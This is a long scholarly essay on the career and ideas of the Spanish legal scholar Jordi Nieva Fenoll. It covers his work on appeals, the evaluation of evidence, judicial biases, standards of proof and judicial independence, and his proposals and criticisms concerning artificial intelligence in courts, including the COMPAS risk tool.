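# The career of Jordi Nieva Fenoll, from the law of evidence to artificial intelligence in the courts

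## Education, academic career and the chair in Barcelona

Jordi Nieva Fenoll (born in Barcelona in 1970) is a Spanish legal scholar who has held a chair in procedural law at the University of Barcelona since May 2011. His first books were about appeals to supreme courts. He later turned to evidence, judicial doubt and the psychology of judging, and in 2018 he published *Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial*, an early Spanish monograph on artificial intelligence in the courts. He also writes textbooks and comments publicly on the independence of judges.

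Procedural law (Derecho Procesal) governs how courts hear and decide cases. It determines who may sue, which court hears the case, what evidence the parties may bring, how the judge reaches a decision and who may challenge it. Spanish law faculties teach civil and criminal procedure together as a separate discipline, so a specialist can work on both, as Nieva Fenoll has throughout his career.

### Some basic concepts

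Much of his later work concerns the evaluation of evidence, which modern European courts leave largely to the judge. Under free evaluation, the judge weighs each witness, document and expert report by reason and experience. The older system, legal proof, fixed those weights by law. In its medieval form, two eyewitnesses who agreed were full proof, but a single eyewitness was not, however convincing the judge found him. Legal proof restrained arbitrary judges, but it also obliged honest judges to accept a false story if two witnesses had prepared it well. Parts of the system survive in Spanish civil procedure, for instance in the special force of notarial documents. Free evaluation avoids such absurd results, but it leaves open what reason and experience require in a given case, and how anyone could show that a judge had weighed the evidence badly.

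Immediacy (inmediación) is the principle that the judge who decides must have seen and heard the evidence in person. The usual justification is that a written record loses a witness's hesitations and tone. In practice, the principle makes appeal judges, who often have only the record, hesitate to overturn a trial judge's view of who was telling the truth.

A standard of proof sets how strongly the evidence must support a fact before a court may treat it as proved. Criminal courts commonly require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts in the English-speaking world require only that the fact be more likely than not. A judge who weighs the same evidence in the same way can therefore reach opposite results in a criminal trial and a civil one.

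Res judicata bars anyone from retrying a case that a court has finally decided, so a creditor who has lost a suit over a debt cannot take the same suit to another judge. A court that later hears a connected dispute must also accept the earlier ruling as its starting point.

### The doctorate and the books on appeals

Nieva Fenoll already held a doctorate in law when his first book appeared in 1998 under the name "Jorge", the Castilian form of Jordi. The book dealt with the appeal on points of law to what was then the Court of Justice of the European Communities. In its acknowledgements (*Agradecimientos*), he thanked Manuel Serra Domínguez, whom he called "mi Maestro", for directing the work, and singled out such appeals as his teacher's special expertise. Serra Domínguez spent almost his whole academic career in Barcelona. The University of Barcelona set up a research chair in his name five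 years after his death, according to its *Professor Manuel Serra Domínguez Chair on Studies of Procedural Law* (2018).

The book very probably grew out of Nieva's doctoral thesis. It had an academic director, and he mentioned a fuller comparative study from an earlier phase of the work. But he did not call it a thesis there, and the date of his doctorate remains uncertain. *Professor Jordi Nieva-Fenoll*, a profile from the procedural law research institute Max Planck Institute Luxembourg, begins his career with the chair of 2011 and lists no law degree, doctorate or earlier post. He was probably teaching by 1998, since the book's *Prólogo* refers to him as "el profesor Nieva".

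He studied the appeal known in continental Europe as cassation, in which a supreme court examines whether the lower court applied the law correctly and quashes the judgment if it did not. The supreme court does not hear the witnesses again or reconsider the trial court's findings of fact. The main purpose of cassation is to have a single court correct legal errors, so that the same statute should mean the same thing everywhere.

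The Communities did not need such an appeal while they had only one court. Julio Pérez Gil, a proceduralist at the University of Valladolid, traced the change to the Single European Act and the opening of a Court of First Instance beneath the Court of Justice. The upper court then needed a way to review the lower one if it was to remain the main guarantor of uniform Community law. Few Spanish lawyers knew much about these courts, and the prologue presents the 1998 book as filling that gap.

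The book's opening chapter, Nieva Fenoll's *Introducción*, calls the new appeal the most important milestone in the history of Community procedural law. He classed it as a hybrid of the French and German models. A French cassation court traditionally quashes the judgment and sends the case to another court for a new decision, whereas the German supreme court can give the final judgment itself when the established facts allow it. The European court may do either. Nieva Fenoll saw no defect in this mixture, because he argued that every legal institution accumulates features from others and that cassation itself had borrowed much of its structure, even though its function was new.

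His second book, *Fact and Law in Criminal Cassation* (2000), examined the distinction between fact and law, on which cassation depends. A murder trial shows why the distinction is hard to draw. That the defendant fired the gun is a finding of fact, and that the killing counts as murder and not manslaughter is a conclusion of law. His intention to kill is harder to place, because the trial court has to infer it from the distance, the number of shots and perhaps a threat the day before, and the legal classification then depends on that inference. A supreme court that refuses to examine such inferences cannot review the decisive step in many trials, but one that does examine them needs some account of what makes an inference from evidence sound, which the rule of free evaluation alone does not provide.

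His work on cassation plausibly led to his later interest in fact-finding, which produced *Evaluation of Evidence* (2010) and a book on doubt in criminal procedure (2013). Years spent studying the border between fact and law would have given him good reason to notice how little guidance the law offered on establishing facts. This connection is an inference from the order and subjects of the books, and his 1998 introduction mentions no such plan.

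Between those two phases he worked across most of the field. He wrote on how criminal investigations begin without a complaint (2001), civil cassation (2003) and procedural substitution (2004), where one person litigates in his own name over a right that belongs to someone else. His essay on which disputes parties may take to arbitration won first prize from the Arbitration Tribunal of Barcelona in 2002. *Res Judicata* (2006) is related to his work on appeals, because a judgment becomes final only when no further appeal is possible. In 2007 he published a book on prima facie judgments, the provisional assessments that judges make before they have heard everything.

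### The chair and his academic standing

Nieva Fenoll became a catedrático, the holder of a chair, at 40, when he had published eight books. This is the highest rank of professor in a Spanish public university. His Max Planck Institute Luxembourg profile, in a version covering publications up to 2015, lists 12 books, over 80 articles and more than 70 conference papers. A later version lists 16 books and over 100 articles. He had gathered most of the articles into two collections, published in 2009 (983 pages) and 2016 (749 pages).

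He has been a visiting professor at five European universities (Münster and Würzburg in Germany, Bologna and LUISS in Italy, and Lyon 2 in France) and at ten in Venezuela, Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Peru. All four of his honorary doctorates up to 2016 came from Peruvian universities, the first from the Universidad Nacional de Ucayali in 2014. These figures measure his output and reach better than his influence on courts or legislators. They also show that his readership is largely in Latin America, where procedural law has long drawn on Spanish writing and a Spanish proceduralist who travels can find a larger audience than at home.

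Nieva Fenoll founded the series "Proceso y Derecho" at the Madrid publisher Marcial Pons with Michele Taruffo, an Italian scholar best known for his theory of evidence and judicial proof. Eduardo Oteiza and Daniel Mitidiero joined them as directors. Working with Taruffo brought Nieva Fenoll close to the debate over whether courts can and should find the truth about facts, which recurs in his books on evidence.

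### Textbooks

His introductory manual, *Derecho Procesal I* (2014), departs from tradition more than most student textbooks. Spanish manuals usually build the subject on jurisdiction, process and action (the right to bring a case before a court). Nieva Fenoll dropped action because he considered it an empty notion that had produced a great deal of theory and helped nobody decide anything. He was also impatient with theories about the nature of process, which he defined simply as the sequence of acts that allows a judge to give judgment.

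The manual's most original part concerns the rights of people who come before a court. Constitutions and treaties set these out in many separate clauses, and he reduced them to three: the right to an impartial judge, the right of defence and the right to res judicata, the finality of judgments. Each depends on the one before it. A defence is useless before a judge who has already taken sides, and a judgment should be final only if the parties had a proper chance to contest it. The right of defence contains nine narrower rights, among them equal treatment, a lawyer, the chance to present evidence and a reasoned decision. His scheme makes finality, the subject of his 2006 monograph, a right of citizens as well as a convenience for the courts.

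A second volume, on civil procedure, followed in 2015. Nieva Fenoll's current introductory manual, *Teoría general del proceso* (2025), is in its second edition. He adapted it to Organic Law 1/2025, which reorganised Spain's courts of first instance.

### Judicial independence

Nieva Fenoll also writes for general readers and has an author page at the online newspaper elDiario.es. Judicial independence is his most persistent public theme. "Proceso y Derecho" includes a collective volume on it, Nieva Fenoll, Oteiza and Andrés Ibáñez's *La independencia judicial* (2019), whose subtitle translates as "a constant siege". His emphasis had shifted by 2025, when his chapter in Navarro Villanueva, Reynal Querol and colleagues' *De la ejecución a la historia del Derecho Procesal* (2025), a volume in honour of the proceduralist Manuel-Jesús Cachón Cadenas, showed him as worried about judges with too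 much power as about judges under pressure.

He began with a judge, in a country he does not name, who once told him in private that he took bribes because he would lose his post or his life if he refused. Bribes there, Nieva Fenoll reported, were between 10 and 30 per cent of the sum in dispute. Nieva Fenoll had been lecturing on judicial independence for about three decades and had always assumed that a judge could resist such pressure if he wished. He added that similar percentages are rumoured in countries without systemic corruption, and that comparing judges' wealth with their salaries would expose many of the culprits.

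But protection from outside influence, he argued, has turned into what he calls judicial autocracy, and he counted himself among the scholars who had contributed to it. Judges who answer only to other judges can substitute their own ideology for the will of parliament at little risk to themselves. He regards *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court assumed the power to strike down statutes, as an unfortunate precedent. In his view, that court's rulings on race, abortion and same-sex marriage were not proper judicial work, even where one might like the result, because the questions were ideological. He proposes a constitutional clause that would let courts annul a statute only if it directly breaches the separation of powers, for example by handing legislative power to the government.

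He conceded that the defence of fundamental rights is a very powerful argument against his view. Parliaments can destroy democracy too, as Germany's did in March 1933 when it passed Hitler's Enabling Act, and he would keep the courts as a barrier against dictatorship. Otherwise, he would trust voters to punish a parliament that curtailed their rights, and he thinks the risk of populism is worth taking. This seems too optimistic. A small, unpopular minority cannot protect itself at the next election. A statute that muzzled the press or narrowed the right to vote might also damage the elections he relies on while leaving the separation of powers formally intact.

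In the chapter, Nieva Fenoll also suggests replacing judicial independence (freedom from other powers) and impartiality (freedom from attachment to the parties) with a single right to a neutral judge, where neutrality means the judge's psychological autonomy in reaching a decision. Lawyers normally treat the two as separate topics, which he considers a mistake because fear of a minister, affection for a litigant and the wish to avoid a quarrel with colleagues all affect the judge in the same way, through emotions and mental shortcuts. He does not expect judges to have no emotions, but thinks these influences do harm when they are strong enough to distort the weighing of evidence or the application of the law.

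## Evidence, doubt and how judges decide

Nieva Fenoll has been interested in the mental shortcuts that affect judges since at least *Enjuiciamiento prima facie* (2007), whose subtitle describes it as an approach to the psychological element in judicial decisions. The book examines how judges reach provisional decisions, a practice he traced to *summatim cognoscere*, a Roman procedure in which the judge disposed of urgent minor cases after a superficial look. Modern law still requires such decisions. A judge who freezes a defendant's assets before trial needs to find only that the claimant appears to be right, and a Spanish investigating judge can formally accuse a suspect on a "rational indication" of guilt.

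He objects to judges who decide the whole case that way. In *¿Estándares de prueba?* (2025), he argued that an ordinary trial exists to make the judge take in all the information carefully. But lawyers then tell the judge to weigh it by "experience", which works fast. He believes judges settle the facts almost instantly, even in cases that have lasted years. He gives no measurements for this, and it probably describes a routine debt claim better than a long murder trial.

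### Heuristics and biases

He takes his explanation from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who began studying heuristics in the 1970s. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a quick, adequate judgement but sometimes produces a predictable error, which psychologists call a bias. In *Inmediación y valoración de la prueba* (2012), Nieva Fenoll accepted that these shortcuts probably lead to the right decision most of the time. His fullest treatment of them, *Los sesgos cognitivos y la prueba*, published in the law journal InDret in January 2025, applies four heuristics to judges.

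He defines representativeness as deciding by what one remembers having worked before, for oneself or for others. In court, a judge hears the outline of a case, matches it with a familiar type of story, such as the jealous husband or the dishonest tenant, and adopts that story while still knowing very little.

Availability makes people overestimate how often striking events happen, which is why many fear flying more than driving. Suppose a judge releases a suspect before trial and the suspect kills someone. The judge remembers the killing vividly, as do colleagues if the newspapers covered it, and they may all start to lock up similar suspects more often.

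Anchoring and adjustment makes a first opinion very hard to give up. Once the judge has pictured what happened, he reinterprets contrary evidence until it fits. Nieva Fenoll compares a lawyer trying to change the judge's mind to someone trying to persuade a voter to support a rival party.

With the affect heuristic, emotion influences the judge's decision. A witness who speaks like the judge, dresses elegantly and has a pleasant smile seems more believable, regardless of the quality of the testimony.

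Confirmation bias, which follows from anchoring, leads people to take information against their opinion as support for it. In *El interrogatorio de menores* (2023), on child witnesses, Nieva Fenoll attributed this bias to police officers and judges who set out to find that abuse took place. They can take a child's denial as a sign of fear, and so as further proof of abuse.

Nieva Fenoll's definitions are looser than the psychologists'. For Tversky and Kahneman, representativeness means judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, which fits his courtroom example better than his own definition does. They studied anchoring mostly with numbers, and the usual legal example is a judge whose sentence moves towards the term the prosecutor requested. He uses "anchoring" for something closer to what psychologists call belief perseverance.

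A bigger weakness is that he offers little evidence of how often judges make these errors. To support his example about pre-trial detention, he cites a report from Argentina's public prosecutors finding that the most vulnerable groups are detained at the highest rates. But poverty, the lack of a fixed address or prejudice could produce the same figures even if no memorable killing had influenced the judges.

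Nieva Fenoll thinks judges should study cognitive psychology and correct lawyers who try to exploit these errors, much as a good journalist corrects a politician in an interview. He would also like parties to be able to appeal on the ground that an identifiable bias affected the judgment. This would be hard to apply, because the party would have to find the bias in the written reasons, and a judge who knows the biases can write reasons that conceal them.

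### What it means to weigh evidence

*La valoración de la prueba* (2010) examines what a judge does when weighing evidence. Nieva Fenoll defined this as perceiving the results of the evidence presented in the case. He argued that perception includes analysis because nobody perceives without interpreting, since a judge who misses the meaning of a detail does not notice it at all. For example, an elderly judge may take the insults in a chat between two young people for real hostility, and a young judge may read affection into an old person's letter when the writer was only using the courtesies learned at school.

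In the 2012 article, which builds on the book, he reviewed the main theories of how judges establish facts and found each incomplete. Descriptions of legal proof and free evaluation classify the rules for weighing evidence but do not explain how judges weigh it. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's idea of mental models comes closer to an explanation. In this account, the judge imagines a story that would explain the evidence and finds it less probable the more alternatives come to mind. A judge who can think of only one story will therefore treat it as proved, however weak it is.

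He also rejected the attempts of some American lawyers to calculate proof with Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the theorem gives

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / [P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not H) × P(not H)]

Bayes' theorem requires P(H), the probability of guilt before the evidence is considered, which courts hardly ever know. Nieva Fenoll is right that the result depends on it. Suppose a forensic match is certain if the accused is guilty and has a one in a hundred chance of occurring if he is innocent. The match raises a prior probability of one in two to 99 per cent, but raises a prior of one in a thousand to only about 9 per cent. His other objection, that a trial is not a random event, is weaker, since a Bayesian can use probability to measure uncertainty about a past event that was not random.

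Nieva Fenoll argues that judges should weigh each kind of evidence with the help of the science that studies it. For witnesses, this is the psychology of testimony, the experimental study of how people perceive, remember and report events. For documents, it is textual semiotics, the study of how texts take their meaning from their context. Judges cannot redo an expert's work, but they can check the expert's training, the clarity of the report, and whether published work supports the methods and other scientists accept them.

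More controversially, Nieva Fenoll wants judges to help collect evidence as well as to admit or exclude what the parties offer. Critics fear that judges would then lose their impartiality. He replies that a judge who excludes evidence already influences the outcome, and that a trained judge would look for all the facts before forming a hypothesis. But people probably cannot search without some hypothesis, and his own account of anchoring gives reason to worry that an early one would sway the judge.

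### The attack on immediacy

Nieva Fenoll does not reject immediacy altogether. In *Oralidad e inmediación en la prueba* (2011), he described how Spanish courts had worked without it. The civil procedure code of 1881 required judges to hear witnesses in person, but many left the task to court staff, who read out the parties' questions in a monotone and usually wrote down a summary of the answers. The judge then assessed a witness he had never seen, using a record that did not give the witness's exact words. Nieva Fenoll called immediacy a legal and social achievement that nobody should give up, and he accepted that judges can assess credibility much better by seeing a witness than by reading the testimony.

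In 2011, and more fiercely in the 2012 article subtitled "the return of the irrational", he attacked how courts had used the principle. Because appeal courts deferred to the judge who had heard the witnesses, trial judges could report the testimony without explaining why they believed it. He compared them to the judges of the early nineteenth century who applied the rules of legal proof mechanically, since he thought both had found a way to avoid giving reasons.

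Nieva Fenoll thinks judges learn nothing of value from a witness's manner. Lying does not reliably cause any physical reaction, and an honest witness may sweat from nerves. Yet people think that a witness who speaks forcefully is telling the truth, and that one who hesitates, sweats, touches his face or looks away is lying. Judges are left with the content of the testimony, which an appeal court can also examine in a transcript or on film. In 2025 he added that 51 experts had signed a statement in 2020 confirming that nobody can detect lies from non-verbal behaviour.

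He traces the belief's survival to the small communities that once judged disputes in assembly. Everyone there had known the witness for years and had some basis for reading his manner, whereas a modern judge first meets the witness in the courtroom.

The argument is convincing against judges who claim to see lies, but much weaker against the strongest legal case for immediacy, which rests on the right to be heard. In 2010, Spain's Constitutional Court decided the case of a man who had been acquitted at trial and then convicted by an appeal court that reassessed the witnesses after watching a video of the trial. The Constitutional Court held that the appeal court had violated his rights by convicting him without a new hearing. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Lacadena Calero v. Spain* (2011). The Spanish Supreme Court had inferred fraudulent intent from the established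 facts without hearing the accused, so he could not explain to that court why he denied it. Nieva Fenoll cites both rulings as examples of the error he opposes. But an accused person has good reason to want to address the judges who may convict him, even if they learn nothing from his face.

Live questioning has also had famous defenders. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher whose writings helped to end legal proof, trusted public questioning to bring out the truth. John Henry Wigmore, the American authority on evidence, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of the truth". Nieva Fenoll considers it a mild form of psychological torture, in which an aggressive lawyer can push a nervous but honest witness into a contradiction. He accepts one use for the judge's presence, which is to ask about points that remain doubtful. This is a larger concession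 than he suggests, because a witness's distance from the event or reason to lie may emerge only when someone asks.

### Credibility criteria and the decline of questioning

In 2012 he offered judges four criteria to replace their impressions:

- **Coherence:** the account does not contradict itself.
- **Context:** the witness can describe the surroundings well enough to show that he was there.
- **Corroboration:** other evidence supports what the witness reports.
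- **No opportunistic remarks:** the witness does not add comments that carry no information and serve only to make him seem truthful.

Nieva Fenoll warned against applying the criteria for assessing credibility mechanically. A crime victim may describe the surroundings badly because the attack absorbed all her attention, and experts often praise their own work, which does not make them less believable. He also added the conditions of perception to the criteria, since a judge has an objective reason to disbelieve a witness who stood too far away or had no light.

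His confidence in the criteria then declined. In a 2020 article on oral hearings during the pandemic, he questioned whether courts gain much from examining parties and witnesses. He gave the reason again in *El interrogatorio de menores*. Criminal courts once had little besides the accused, the victim and the witnesses, but they now have biological and technological evidence of far better quality, and he considered a trial that rests on people's word alone close to a farce. He also conceded that even a psychologist struggles to apply most of the criteria, because nobody can say how much contextual detail is enough, a contradiction need not indicate a lie, and honest people make opportunistic remarks. He thought only corroboration could really be checked. By 2025 he was warning judges against relying on coherence, because a coherent account may be rehearsed.

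Children are the hardest case for this view, because sexual abuse may leave no trace except the child's account. Nieva Fenoll would ban lawyers and judges from questioning children and leave the task to psychologists. He examined one of their main methods, Statement Validity Assessment. The psychologist reads the file and forms hypotheses about where the child's account comes from, such as real abuse, pressure from an adult or a false memory. The psychologist then interviews the child, tests the child's abilities and checks the account against 19 criteria, including coherence, context and amount of detail. The assessment also considers how the account has changed since the first complaint and what motives the child might have for making a false complaint.

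He tested the method against the Daubert criteria, which US courts use to decide whether expert evidence is scientifically sound. It did well on three: researchers designed it to test rival hypotheses, other scientists have reviewed it, and a recording lets others check whether the psychologist followed the proper standards. But it has no established accuracy rate, and scientists do not agree that it is reliable. He concluded that it is far better than questioning by a lawyer but not enough on its own to convict anyone.

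The same test counts against his own 2012 criteria. Coherence and context are also part of the psychologists' method, and if nobody knows how accurate that method is when specialists apply it in full, a judge with a shorter list can hardly expect to do better. His conclusion about children also means that the court will have to acquit when the child's word is the only evidence, including in some cases where the abuse happened. He suggests looking for further support in the child's physical and psychological injuries and in a study of the accused's personality. Studying the accused's personality is risky because the court may convict him for being the type of person who might have done it.

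### Doubt and the presumption of innocence

*La duda en el proceso penal* (2013) is about how a criminal court should deal with uncertainty. Nieva Fenoll's answer centres on the presumption of innocence. *Algunas dudas sobre la duda razonable* (2021), an article on the standard for conviction, quotes him calling it the basic principle and the "keystone" of the whole criminal process. In the book, he treats the presumption as a guide with several purposes, which courts must adapt to each situation, and not only as a rule for settling doubts at the end of a trial. A judge who assumes that someone with a criminal record will offend again abandons the presumption.

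People tend to suspect that anyone on trial has done something, and Nieva Fenoll (2016) looked for the causes of this prejudice in society, in psychology and in the way criminal procedure is organised. His account of anchoring shows that the prejudice is dangerous because a judge who first thinks the accused is probably guilty will find it hard to change that opinion in light of later evidence. The presumption of innocence gives the judge the opposite starting point.

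In *Los sesgos cognitivos y la prueba*, Nieva Fenoll describes doubt as not knowing. He thinks courts constantly answer that a matter is unclear, although lawyers insist that they must always decide and may never give that answer. An acquittal leaves the accused innocent, as he was before the trial, and a civil judge who dismisses an unproved claim also leaves things as they were. So when a judge has one person's word against another's, and nothing else supports either account, he need not choose whom to believe and should conclude that he cannot tell.

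This works better for criminal cases than for civil ones. When a judge cannot tell whether a debt is owed, the creditor usually loses it for good because of res judicata. The law has to decide which party bears the loss in such cases, and psychology cannot settle that question.

### The dispute over standards of proof

In *¿Estándares de prueba?*, Nieva Fenoll argues, partly on historical grounds, that the existing standards of proof are nearly useless. Around 1200 the jurist Azo distinguished three levels of proof: half proof, which came from circumstantial evidence, full proof, and a still higher level for criminal cases. Nieva Fenoll matches these with the modern common-law standards: the preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence (an intermediate standard for some civil cases) and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Medieval law at least specified what counted as full proof,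 whereas the "clear and convincing" standard depends mostly on what the individual judge finds persuasive.

The age of the standards of proof is a weak argument against them. Nieva Fenoll's more serious objection is that they let judges present intuition as a reasoned finding. A judge forms an impression and then writes that the evidence has convinced him beyond reasonable doubt. That phrase describes the judge's state of mind in technical language, so an appeal court has nothing to check. In a 2022 article that shares its main title with his 2018 book, *Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial*, Nieva Fenoll observed that courts convict people on this standard without specifying when the evidence meets it.

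Jordi Ferrer Beltrán, a philosopher of law at the University of Girona, agrees that a judge's conviction justifies nothing, but concludes that the law needs better standards. *Prueba sin convicción* (Ferrer Beltrán, 2025), now in its second edition, explains what standards are for, how to formulate them and how they relate to due process and the duty to give reasons. The standard he proposed for criminal cases in 2007 requires that the hypothesis of guilt explain the available evidence coherently, and that any new facts it predicts turn out to be true. The court must also have refuted every other plausible explanation compatible with innocence, except those invented merely to save the accused. Suppose that a man's fingerprints are on the knife that killed his flatmate. If he was the killer, his clothes probably had blood on them, so the court can ask whether the police found any. It must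 also refute the explanation that he left the prints while cooking. An appeal court can check each step without knowing how sure the trial judge felt.

Nieva Fenoll reviewed the first edition in 2021. In 2012 he had accepted that this kind of approach is very useful for making judges explain themselves, but objected that it does not explain where the judge gets the hypotheses, or the generalisations that connect them with the evidence. If both come from experience, the judge is again relying on intuition, only at an earlier stage. In the example, somebody still has to decide whether the cooking explanation is plausible.

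Nieva Fenoll has found a real gap, but it does not make standards useless. A judge who must state why he rejected the cooking explanation exposes his generalisation to criticism, which is what Nieva Fenoll himself demands of judges. His alternative also needs a standard. Even with perfect knowledge of the psychology of testimony, a court would know only how strongly the evidence supports guilt. It would still need to know how strong that support must be to convict, which depends on how many guilty people a society is prepared to acquit to avoid convicting an innocent one. The legal philosopher González Lagier, in *Presunción de inocencia, verdad y objetividad*, describes reducing the risk of convicting the innocent as the ultimate purpose of the presumption of innocence. A court that takes the presumption as seriously as Nieva Fenoll does must therefore set a threshold, and under Ferrer Beltrán's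 proposal others can at least examine it.

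## From the study of evidence to the 2018 book on artificial intelligence

### Why intuition is hard to program

By the time Nieva Fenoll wrote about artificial intelligence, he already believed that judges often decide mechanically or by intuition and find their reasons afterwards. In his 2022 article, he observed that most lawyers can find a judgment convincing without being able to say exactly why, but that a programmer needs that explanation to write software for courts. A judge who writes only that a witness seemed sincere does not provide it.

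Nieva Fenoll compared judges with doctors. Courts still rely on the judge's "clinical eye", as patients once relied on the doctor's, but medicine has since developed many diagnostic tests from empirical research. No sensible doctor now makes a diagnosis from the few symptoms a patient happens to mention. He added that doctors order too many tests, and that judges should not copy them in that. He thinks artificial intelligence will be able to help lawyers as it already helps doctors, once lawyers justify their findings in the same way.

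The comparison leaves out how medicine learns which tests work. A surgeon or pathologist can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but a court seldom learns whether the person it convicted was guilty. Nieva Fenoll concedes in the same article that errors in old cases mostly stay hidden. Psychologists get around this by staging an event and comparing it with what witnesses report. But watching a staged theft is very different from being threatened with a knife, so courts have to apply the results with some caution.

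In *Inteligencia artificial y justicia*, Nieva Fenoll (2024) proposed using questionnaires to collect the missing reasons. Judges would explain, in more detail than in their judgments, why they believed a witness, trusted an expert or preferred one reading of a statute. They could start with a few selected cases. If he is right about intuition, though, the answers may be unreliable, because a judge who decided by instinct and found reasons afterwards will probably give those same reasons on the questionnaire.

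Programmers can also do without explicit reasons, because a program can learn from thousands of old files which features usually go with a conviction, even if nobody can explain the pattern. Nieva Fenoll rejects this method because he thinks that loading all past judgments into a system like ChatGPT would reproduce old errors and stop case law from developing. His argument about reasons therefore explains what a good tool would need, but it does not show that a tool can't be built without them.

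### The 2018 book

The six chapters of Nieva Fenoll's 2018 book cover the uses of artificial intelligence in litigation, the psychology of judicial decisions, interim measures such as pre-trial detention, the evaluation of evidence, the judgment itself, and human rights. He distinguishes processing a case and searching for information, which machines can do fairly easily, from the mental work of judging, which is much harder to reproduce. His thesis is that artificial intelligence normally helps judges write judgments and does not replace the judges.

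He holds this view even though he is critical of how judges work. He wrote that a judge is often "much more mechanical than a machine", and that overwork makes this worse because judges then rely more on mental shortcuts. But machines also make crude generalisations. His example is Facebook's automatic removal of the famous photograph of a Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack, because she was naked. He also thinks people can correct confirmation bias more easily than a machine can, since the machine's past decisions become the data for its next ones, and he wrote that artificial intelligence tends to "fossilise" decisions.

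The chapter on evidence begins with legal proof, whose fixed rules would have suited a computer well. Free evaluation has no such rules, so software can help only with the parts of the evidence that someone has made explicit.

Nieva Fenoll also predicted that judges would write shorter reasons, because they would explain only what the machine had not done. This is an uncomfortable forecast from someone who had spent years demanding better reasons from judges. He acknowledged that reasons are essential to the defence and to preventing arbitrary decisions.

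Onfray Vivanco (2019), a lawyer at Chile's State Defence Council, reviewed the book chapter by chapter and praised it as realistic, neither enthusiastic nor alarmed. He disagreed only with Nieva Fenoll's comparison of the algorithm to written law, which also directs the judge from outside. He replied that an algorithm is not law. The review opens with warm praise for Nieva Fenoll's personal qualities, so it is better evidence of a friendly reception than of how well the book's arguments withstand criticism.

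The book also found readers in Brazil. Its second, revised edition in Portuguese, Nieva-Fenoll's *Inteligência artificial e processo judicial* (2025), was translated by Elie Pierre Eid and reached its third printing in May 2025. This edition keeps the six chapters of the 2018 book and their subdivisions, although language models had since changed the field.

### A tool for weighing testimony

The 2022 article describes a program that would help judges weigh testimony. It would prompt the judge to consider how well the witness could see (distance, light, alcohol or drugs, stress), any motive to lie, and the credibility criteria from Nieva Fenoll's earlier work. The judge would enter an assessment of each point. Nieva Fenoll gives no worked case, but a robbery at night can illustrate how the program might be used.

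Suppose a woman testifies that at one in the morning she saw a man threaten a passer-by with a knife and take his phone. She identifies the accused as the robber. The judge enters the details, and the tool responds with alerts:

| What the judge enters | What the tool points out |
|---|---|
| She stood 30 metres away and the street lamp was broken | She could have seen a robbery without seeing the robber's face well. Did anyone measure the light there? |
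| She had drunk three glasses of wine and was frightened | Both can impair memory for detail, and witnesses tend to look at a knife instead of a face. |
| A shop camera recorded the robbery but not the robber's face | This supports her account that a robbery took place, but not her identification. |
| She said that she never forgets a face | The remark carries no information and may serve only to make her more believable. |
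| Motive to lie: blank | Does she know the accused? |

The judge may have believed or disbelieved her testimony as a whole. The alerts make it easier to accept that she saw a robbery while doubting that she can identify the robber. The tool could then help draft this part of the judgment from what the judge entered.

Nieva Fenoll did not want the program to produce a credibility score, because he hoped to avoid some of the errors of risk assessment tools. In *Inteligencia artificial y justicia*, he added that software should not make evaluations that a judge can simply copy. A busy judge who reads "72 per cent credible" may stop thinking about the witness, and the number could anchor the judge's assessment. The score would also be hard to justify, because psychologists can show that poor light makes identification less reliable in general, but not how much it affected a particular witness.

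Without a score, the judge still has to combine all these points and may fall back on intuition to do so. A judge who believed the witness from the start may also enter 20 metres instead of 30, or describe the light as adequate. But the entries would remain on record, and an appeal court could compare them with the evidence, which it cannot do with a statement that the witness seemed sincere. The criteria are the weaker part of the design. Nieva Fenoll has since lost confidence in most of them, and would now have difficulty justifying alerts about coherence or opportunistic remarks.

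### Rival hypotheses and expert reports

He also proposed a program that would take the evidence entered by a judge and use old cases to generate hypotheses about what happened. He took the idea from ALIBI, an earlier program that constructs innocent explanations for an accused person's behaviour.

In the robbery, the police found the stolen phone in the accused's flat, and the judge assumes that he took it from the victim. The program might suggest that he bought it the next day, or that the victim gave it to him to settle a debt and invented the robbery. The judge could then look for evidence of each possibility, such as messages between the accused and a seller, or earlier calls between him and the victim. Nieva Fenoll thinks such suggestions would be most useful when the judge decides what evidence to admit and how to examine it, and that they would guard against confirmation bias.

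A program that suggests hypotheses from past cases would partly answer Nieva Fenoll's objection that Ferrer Beltrán's standard of proof does not explain where judges get their hypotheses. A large collection of cases contains more possibilities than one judge can remember. He saw two drawbacks. The program would not be creative, so it might offer only stories from the past, and it would repeat the errors of any old cases that courts had decided wrongly.

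The creativity problem has become much smaller. Nieva Fenoll published the article in May 2022, when he thought artificial intelligence had stalled, and ChatGPT appeared six months later. Language models can write an explanation that matches no earlier case. They can also write fifty, and the judge has to decide which are plausible enough to investigate. Inherited error remains a problem because these models also learn from old material.

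Nieva Fenoll's 2018 proposals for expert evidence were more modest. According to Onfray Vivanco, Nieva Fenoll thought software could help assess an expert's qualifications and detect wrong calculations, disproportionate measurements, and conclusions that do not fit the expert's own data.

A program could run such a check on a report about a road accident. An expert can estimate a car's speed from the length of its skid marks with the formula v = √(2μgd), where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, g is the acceleration due to gravity and d is the braking distance. With a coefficient of 0.7 and marks 30 metres long, the car was travelling at about 73 kilometres per hour. If the expert wrote 93, the program would immediately detect an error that most judges would miss. But if the road was wet and the coefficient was actually 0.45, the correct speed is about 59. The program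 would detect this error only if it also checked the choice of 0.7 against the weather that night.

### The case against COMPAS

Nieva Fenoll is far more hostile to risk assessment tools. His main example is COMPAS, a program from the US company Northpointe that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. US courts have used it in decisions on pre-trial release, sentencing and parole. Its 137 items cover matters such as previous arrests, gang membership, drug use and behaviour in prison. Northpointe keeps the program's workings secret as intellectual property.

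Nieva Fenoll first argues that a risk score does not prove guilt. He wrote in 2018 that an alcoholic may be more inclined to violence than other people, but that this does not show that the alcoholic committed a particular killing. At most, it may help the court estimate later whether that person will reoffend. This is a sound objection to using risk scores as evidence of guilt, but it does not apply when a court only has to decide whether to release someone.

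The figure of 137 items is a little misleading. Northpointe, now Equivant, has said that most of them assess what help or supervision a person needs, and that the risk score uses only six inputs. Outsiders cannot fully check this, which supports his complaint about secrecy.

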